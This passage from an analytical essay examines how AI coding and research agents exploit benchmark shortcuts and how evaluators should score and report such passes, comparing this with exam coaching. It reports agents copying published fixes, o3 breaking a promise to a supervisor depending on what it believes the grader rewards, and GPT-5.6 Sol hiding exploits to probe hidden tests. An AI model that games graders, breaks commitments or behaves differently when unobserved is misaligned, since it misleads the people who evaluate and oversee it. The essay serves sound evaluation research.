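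The models that take agentic tasks change quickly, which is a problem that exam items mostly don't face. In the audit by Luo and colleagues, which included 49 matched SWE-bench Pro tasks, Fable 5 committed violations on 25 tasks where the older Opus 4.7 did not, and the reverse happened on only one. The comparison between GPT-5.6 Sol and the older GPT-5.1 was more lopsided, at 70 to one. Differences in the models' access to version history and the internet could explain part of this. Even so, a reviewer who had tested these tasks only with the older models would have missed most of the shortcuts that the newer ones used.

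Designers can prepare for stronger agents by giving today's attackers an advantage, such as access to the verifier's code. On one KernelBench task, the weaker model found an exploit twice when it could read the code, while the stronger Gemini model failed to find it in 49 attacks without that access. This approach has limits, since unhinted attacks on the repaired Terminal-Bench tasks still succeeded 17% of the time. Maintainers should record which models attacked a task, what information they had and how many attempts they made, so that later users can judge when the task needs another review.

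## Instructions, training and the scoring of shortcut passes

A task needs repair only if using its shortcut should not count as showing the skill being tested, and people disagree about when it should count. The answer also affects what designers should tell agents before a test and how they should score passes that use a shortcut.

### When a shortcut counts as the skill

On one view, finding an unintended route is a form of competence. A hacker who enters a server through a flaw the test's designer overlooked has still entered the server, and an engineer who looks up a known fix has still fixed the bug. Marking these attempts as failures rewards agents for guessing what the designer had in mind.

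The opposing view is based on how people use scores, mostly to predict how an agent will do on other work. If an agent passes by using a shortcut that exists only on the benchmark, its score will be too high for any job without such a shortcut. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* takes this position. It argues that a score supports a claim about a skill only if the test keeps that skill necessary for success, a requirement it calls protocol validity. On this view, it doesn't matter whether the agent broke a rule.

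Both views are reasonable. The choice between them depends on whether the same shortcut would also be available in the work the score is meant to predict.

On some CVE-Bench tasks, agents had to stop a server from responding and did so by flooding it with data. If a company wants to know whether an agent could take its website offline, the flood should count as a pass, provided it would also overwhelm a real website and not just a small test server. It should not count if a researcher wants to know whether agents can exploit newly published vulnerabilities. Many vulnerabilities matter because they let an attacker steal data, and flooding a server doesn't help with that.

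The second task comes from the AutoLab benchmark and concerns sorting networks, which are fixed sequences of comparisons that put any list of a given length in order. The task identified a published network with 60 comparisons. The agent wrote out that network, with no sign of having searched for one, and received full marks. An engineer who needed the network should do the same. But the task's name, "discover_sorting", suggests that its designers wanted to measure discovery, and the score does not show whether the agent could find a good network for a length with no published network.

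Some shortcuts are hard to defend for any purpose. In a test of causal discovery, a program has to work out from data which variables influence which others. The test's data generator always listed causes before their effects, and a method that relied on this order scored 0.639 instead of 0.018. The code was valid and broke no rule, but variables in real data are rarely listed in this order.

The same paper measures score inflation with a "Mislead gap", the score obtained through a shortcut minus the score on the same task without it. Its largest set of cases comes from Frontier Science, a benchmark of expert science problems. The audit found a shortcut in 67% of two models' 494 passing attempts, usually copying the solution from the paper behind the problem. In a hand-labelled subset, attempts that closely matched the source paper averaged 0.850 and the rest averaged 0.403, a gap of 0.447.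 The agents' own behaviour determined which group each attempt fell into, so part of the gap may reflect other differences between the attempts.

Designers can avoid much of the dispute by saying in advance which claim a score supports. Schools do this when they set open-book and closed-book exams on the same subject. A benchmark could report one score with web access and another without it, and readers could use the score whose conditions best match their own work.

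### Telling agents which routes are closed

Exam instructions usually state whether wrong answers lose marks, so everyone knows when guessing is likely to raise their score. Coding agents often receive no equivalent guidance about looking up solutions.

Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcutting the Fix*, tested the effect of explicitly forbidding shortcuts. They added a passage to the usual prompt telling the agent to write its own solution using only the current state of the project. The passage prohibited, among other things, reading the project's public repository, looking at later commits, searching installed packages for the code and recalling the code from memory. They also warned the agent that even a correct solution would be discarded if it had looked for outside help.

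Three open-weight models attempted each of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Multilingual three times. Three language models judged each trajectory by majority vote. The table shows the results with internet access, as shares of all attempts.

| Model | Standard prompt: passed | Passed with help from an exploit | Originality prompt: passed | Passed with help from an exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 80.6% | 35.7% | 73.4% | 2.9% |
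| GLM-5.3 Flash | 87.7% | 63.9% | 75.3% | 2.9% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash Next | 89.6% | 72.1% | 76.9% | 5.7% |

Pass rates fell by 7–13 points, much less than the number of exploit-aided passes. They ended within about two points of the same models' rates with the standard prompt and no internet. On DeepSWE, a set of 113 original programming tasks where few exploits had succeeded, pass rates changed by between −5.6 and +4.7 points. The prompt therefore seems to have reduced the models' ability to solve tasks only slightly.

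It is less certain how close the originality prompt came to eliminating exploits. Judges already struggle to detect recalled solutions, and an agent told not to recall them may be less likely to mention them in its written reasoning. Two of the researchers checked Qwen's attempts at 100 tasks. With the standard prompt and internet access, they found successful exploits in 88 attempts and the judges found them in 91. With the originality prompt, the researchers found 33 and the judges found only 10. By the researchers' labels, the prompt cut exploits by more than half but did not come close to eliminating them. The sample favoured tasks whose results differed between conditions, so these rates can't be generalised to the whole benchmark.

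Other instructions have had smaller effects. The warning in BAITBENCH lowered reward hacking by only 6.2 points on average. Roth and colleagues found that telling five models to follow the rules reduced hacking in the text-based games with planted shortcuts. Forbidding hacking outright reduced it further but did not eliminate it.

Of the several things that could account for the difference, the most important is probably where the shortcut lies. Downloading a published fix is a separate action, so an agent can comply with a ban by not doing it. In BAITBENCH the shortcut is in the data, so an agent looking for the most accurate model may use it without taking any separate step. To comply, the agent has to recognise that a method is invalid and then accept a worse result on the metric it was told to minimise.

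The wording also differed. Ludwig and colleagues named specific actions and attached a penalty, while the BAITBENCH warning was about kinds of flaw, such as leakage and duplicated data. In preliminary runs on another benchmark, where agents had to improve a small language model, Prasad and colleagues found weak evidence that specific bans matter. Agents cheated in none of four runs under the original rules, but in four of five after the researchers removed the rules against particular cheats, such as training on the test data. These runs used different models and time limits, and such small trials can be misleading. In another small trial, asking agents to log their experiments appeared to stop the cheating, but agents in BAITBENCH had the same instruction and still cheated.

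BAITBENCH's broad definition of reward hacking also explains some of the gap, because an instruction cannot prevent what an agent does without noticing. Differences between models also matter, since the same warning lowered GPT-5.4's rate by 24.4 points and raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's by 8.3. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to test both prompts on both kinds of task, with and without the threat to discard solutions.

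### Coaching students and training models

Coaching is meant to have a lasting effect, unlike instructions, which change what an examinee does on one test. Hao, Baird and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Test Preparation on Performance of Large-Scale Educational Tests*, combined 28 experimental studies and found that preparation raised scores by 0.26 standard deviations (95% interval 0.10 to 0.42). A gain of that size would move an average student to about the 60th percentile. Three features significantly affected the gain, including whether the course taught test-taking skills. Practice tests and sample questions made little difference.

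Earlier reviews that Hao and colleagues summarise found similar or smaller effects. Short courses focused on the test raised scores by 0.17 standard deviations, and SAT coaching raised them by 0.09 on the verbal section and 0.16 on mathematics. A course in broad thinking skills raised scores by 0.66, but that figure is from a single study.

Test-wiseness does not explain all of these gains. Students may also become familiar with the format, learn more of the subject or improve their general reasoning, and a gain that comes from learning the subject is legitimate. The evidence on cue use alone is narrower. Gibb's trained students did better on items that could be answered only by using cues, but 15 minutes of coaching did not help students answer SAT questions without the passages. Practice at writing questions may also teach people to exploit them. *Creating assessments as an active learning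 strategy* reports that students trained to write multiple-choice questions felt better able to spot flawed questions and likely answers, although this finding relies on the students' own impressions.

The closest counterpart for language models is reinforcement learning, where a grader decides which attempts to reward. A model could learn to do the task or to work out what the grader will reward. These are hard to tell apart because they lead to the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards doing the task.

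Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated them by changing what a model believes about its grader. The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, worked in three steps:

1. They generated thousands of documents, such as news articles and internal memos, in which the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. A second set reversed the two preferences.
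2. They trained one copy of the model on each set.
3. They gave both copies the same task and compared what they did.

The grader's preference was not simply stated in the prompt, because a model might disbelieve it or realise it was being tested. Giving the leadership the opposite preference also mattered, because in early trials that described only one party's preference, models tended to assume that the others shared it.

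In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it could finish the work only by using that tool. The researchers tested an early and a late version of o3 from a training run that included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
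| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded. The same was true in a second task, which gave the model an incentive to falsify reports.

The team also tested four versions of o3 on 14 sets of tasks using harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. As training went on, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users and developers, though the increase was clear on only two of the four main sets of tasks and uncertain on the other two. Conflicts that did not involve the grader changed much less, so the model had not just become more responsive to everything in the documents. These results come from one training run and describe intermediate versions of o3, not the model OpenAI released.

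Training that rewards cheating seems to strengthen a model's tendency to follow the grader's preference. On one style choice, Højmark and colleagues found that the open model gpt-oss-120b shifted towards that preference by an average of 33 points, while a version trained to reward-hack shifted by 86. Kimi K2.5 shifted by 2 points, compared with 15 for its reward-hacking version.

The coaching studies measure gains in scores, whereas the o3 study measures whose preferences a model follows, so nobody can tell from these figures which effect is larger. A coached student usually learns test-taking tricks in a few hours, after years of learning the subject from people who were not marking the exam. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, a model learns both the skill and any trick that satisfies the grader from the same signal, and more training could strengthen both.

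If some coding agents follow the grader in this way, that might help explain why the originality prompt worked so well. The agent can infer what the grader will reward from the prompt's threat to discard copied solutions. An agent that complied for this reason might go back to copying once it believed nobody would check.

### Why the correction for guessing does not carry over

Exam boards sometimes adjust scores for lucky guesses by formula scoring:

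Corrected score = R − W/(k − 1)

R is the number of right answers, W the number of wrong answers and k the number of options per item. Suppose a student knows 60 of 100 four-option items and guesses blindly on the other 40. On average, 10 guesses succeed and 30 fail, so R is 70 and W is 30. The corrected score is 70 − 30/3 = 60, which is the number of items the student knew.

The formula works because blind guessing produces wrong answers at a known rate of three for every correct guess. It undercorrects for test-wise students, who guess correctly more often. If the same student could use cues to rule out two options on each unknown item, 20 guesses would be right and 20 wrong. The corrected score would be 80 − 20/3 ≈ 73, although the student still knows only 60 answers.

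The formula fails almost completely for agents. A programming task has no fixed number of options, and if k stands for all the patches an agent could write, the correction is practically zero. More importantly, a reliable shortcut produces no failures, so its use can't be estimated from them. An agent that copied all 100 fixes would have no wrong answers and would keep its full score.

Formula scoring also discourages guessing, because examinees know that they lose marks for wrong answers. The threat to discard copied solutions is a similar deterrent, but it requires someone to detect the copying, while an exam board only has to count wrong answers.

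### How much of a pass rate would survive

Without a formula, evaluators have to audit the passes. Suppose an agent passes 70% of tasks and evaluators find an integrity gap of 30%, meaning that 30% of those passes were unearned. Unearned passes then account for 0.30 × 70 = 21 percentage points of the pass rate, and earned passes account for the other 49.

With the shortcut blocked, the agent might still solve some of the tasks it had passed that way, as agents did in the sealed reruns. If q is the share of those tasks that it would still pass, then

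Pass rate with the shortcut blocked = 49% + q × 21%

The result is 49% if the agent could solve none of them and 70% if it could solve them all. An audit alone can't narrow this range.

The range can be wide. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Qwen passed 89.6% of attempts with the standard prompt, but exploits contributed to 72.1 points of that, so it earned 17.5%. When the prompt told it to work independently, it passed 71.2% without any exploit that the judges detected. If the prompt did not affect its other work, Qwen could solve (71.2 − 17.5)/72.1, or about 74%, of what it had passed with an exploit without one. The same calculation gives 72% for DeepSeek and 76% for GLM. These figures are close to the three-quarters implied by Cursor's rerun and the 68% that Dan and colleagues found after blocking GitHub.

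If q is 0.75, the agent in the example would pass about 65% of tasks. But 0.75 is a poor default for other benchmarks, because all of these estimates come from public software tasks. The judges also probably missed some recalled solutions, which would make the estimates of q too high. After Luo and colleagues repaired the industrial robot task to remove the shortcut, only one of nine attempts passed.

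A rerun could also score outside these limits. It could fall below 49% if the audit missed some unearned passes or if blocking the shortcut removed a legitimate tool. It could exceed 70% if the model wasted less effort looking for shortcuts. On DeepSWE without internet access, DeepSeek passed 40.1% of attempts with the standard prompt and 44.8% with the originality prompt. It had looked for a shortcut in 87% of all attempts with the standard prompt, so the originality prompt may have saved it wasted effort, although a difference this small could be due to chance.

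### Reporting the result

An evaluator can count a shortcut pass as a success, count it as a failure or leave the attempt out. METR (2026) did all three in a report on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic agent software. Each method gave an estimate of the model's time horizon, which is how long a person takes to complete tasks at which the model succeeds half the time. The table compares METR's figures with the invented example.

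| Treatment of shortcut passes | Invented example | Time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 49% | 11.3 hours (95% interval 5–40) |
| Leave out | 62% | 71 hours (13–11,400) |
| Count as successes | 70% | Over 270 hours |

Leaving the attempts out changes which tasks the score covers. In the example, it leaves 49 passes among 79 tasks. If agents take shortcuts mainly on hard tasks, the remaining tasks are easier than the full set. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the exclusion removed all the data on several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. The hack-free win rate that Roth and colleagues report for their games has the same weakness, since it covers only games in which the model did not hack.

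The most useful report would give the raw pass rate, the earned pass rate and the pass rate from a rerun with the shortcut blocked. In the example, these might be 70%, 49% and 65%. The report should also state what the instructions allowed, whether the agent had web access, and how often the auditors mistook an earned pass for a shortcut or missed a shortcut. METR believes that prompts and exact task wording affect how often models cheat, so pass rates are hard to compare without these details.

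Which figure deserves most weight depends on whether overestimating or underestimating the model's ability would do more harm. A company choosing a coding agent loses most from an inflated score, so it has reason to favour the earned rate. When the skill is dangerous, such as attacking computer systems, an underestimate can be worse, because counting shortcuts as failures could make a capable model look safe.

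Suppose a developer has decided to add safeguards to any model that could pass 60% of a set of hacking tasks. With a range of 49–70%, the developer can't tell whether this model meets that threshold. The developer should rerun the tasks with the shortcut blocked or, if that isn't possible, add the safeguards anyway. If the top of the range were 55%, the shortcuts would not affect the decision, provided that the model was trying to do well.

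METR faced a similar problem with GPT-5.6 Sol and did not consider any of its three figures a robust measurement. It still judged that the model fell short of OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement, basing this on other benchmark results and the long-term trend in capabilities.

A shortcut can also be direct evidence of a dangerous skill. In METR's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a hidden test suite. That makes its score on the software task meaningless, but an evaluator testing whether a model can get around security controls should count the exploits as a success.
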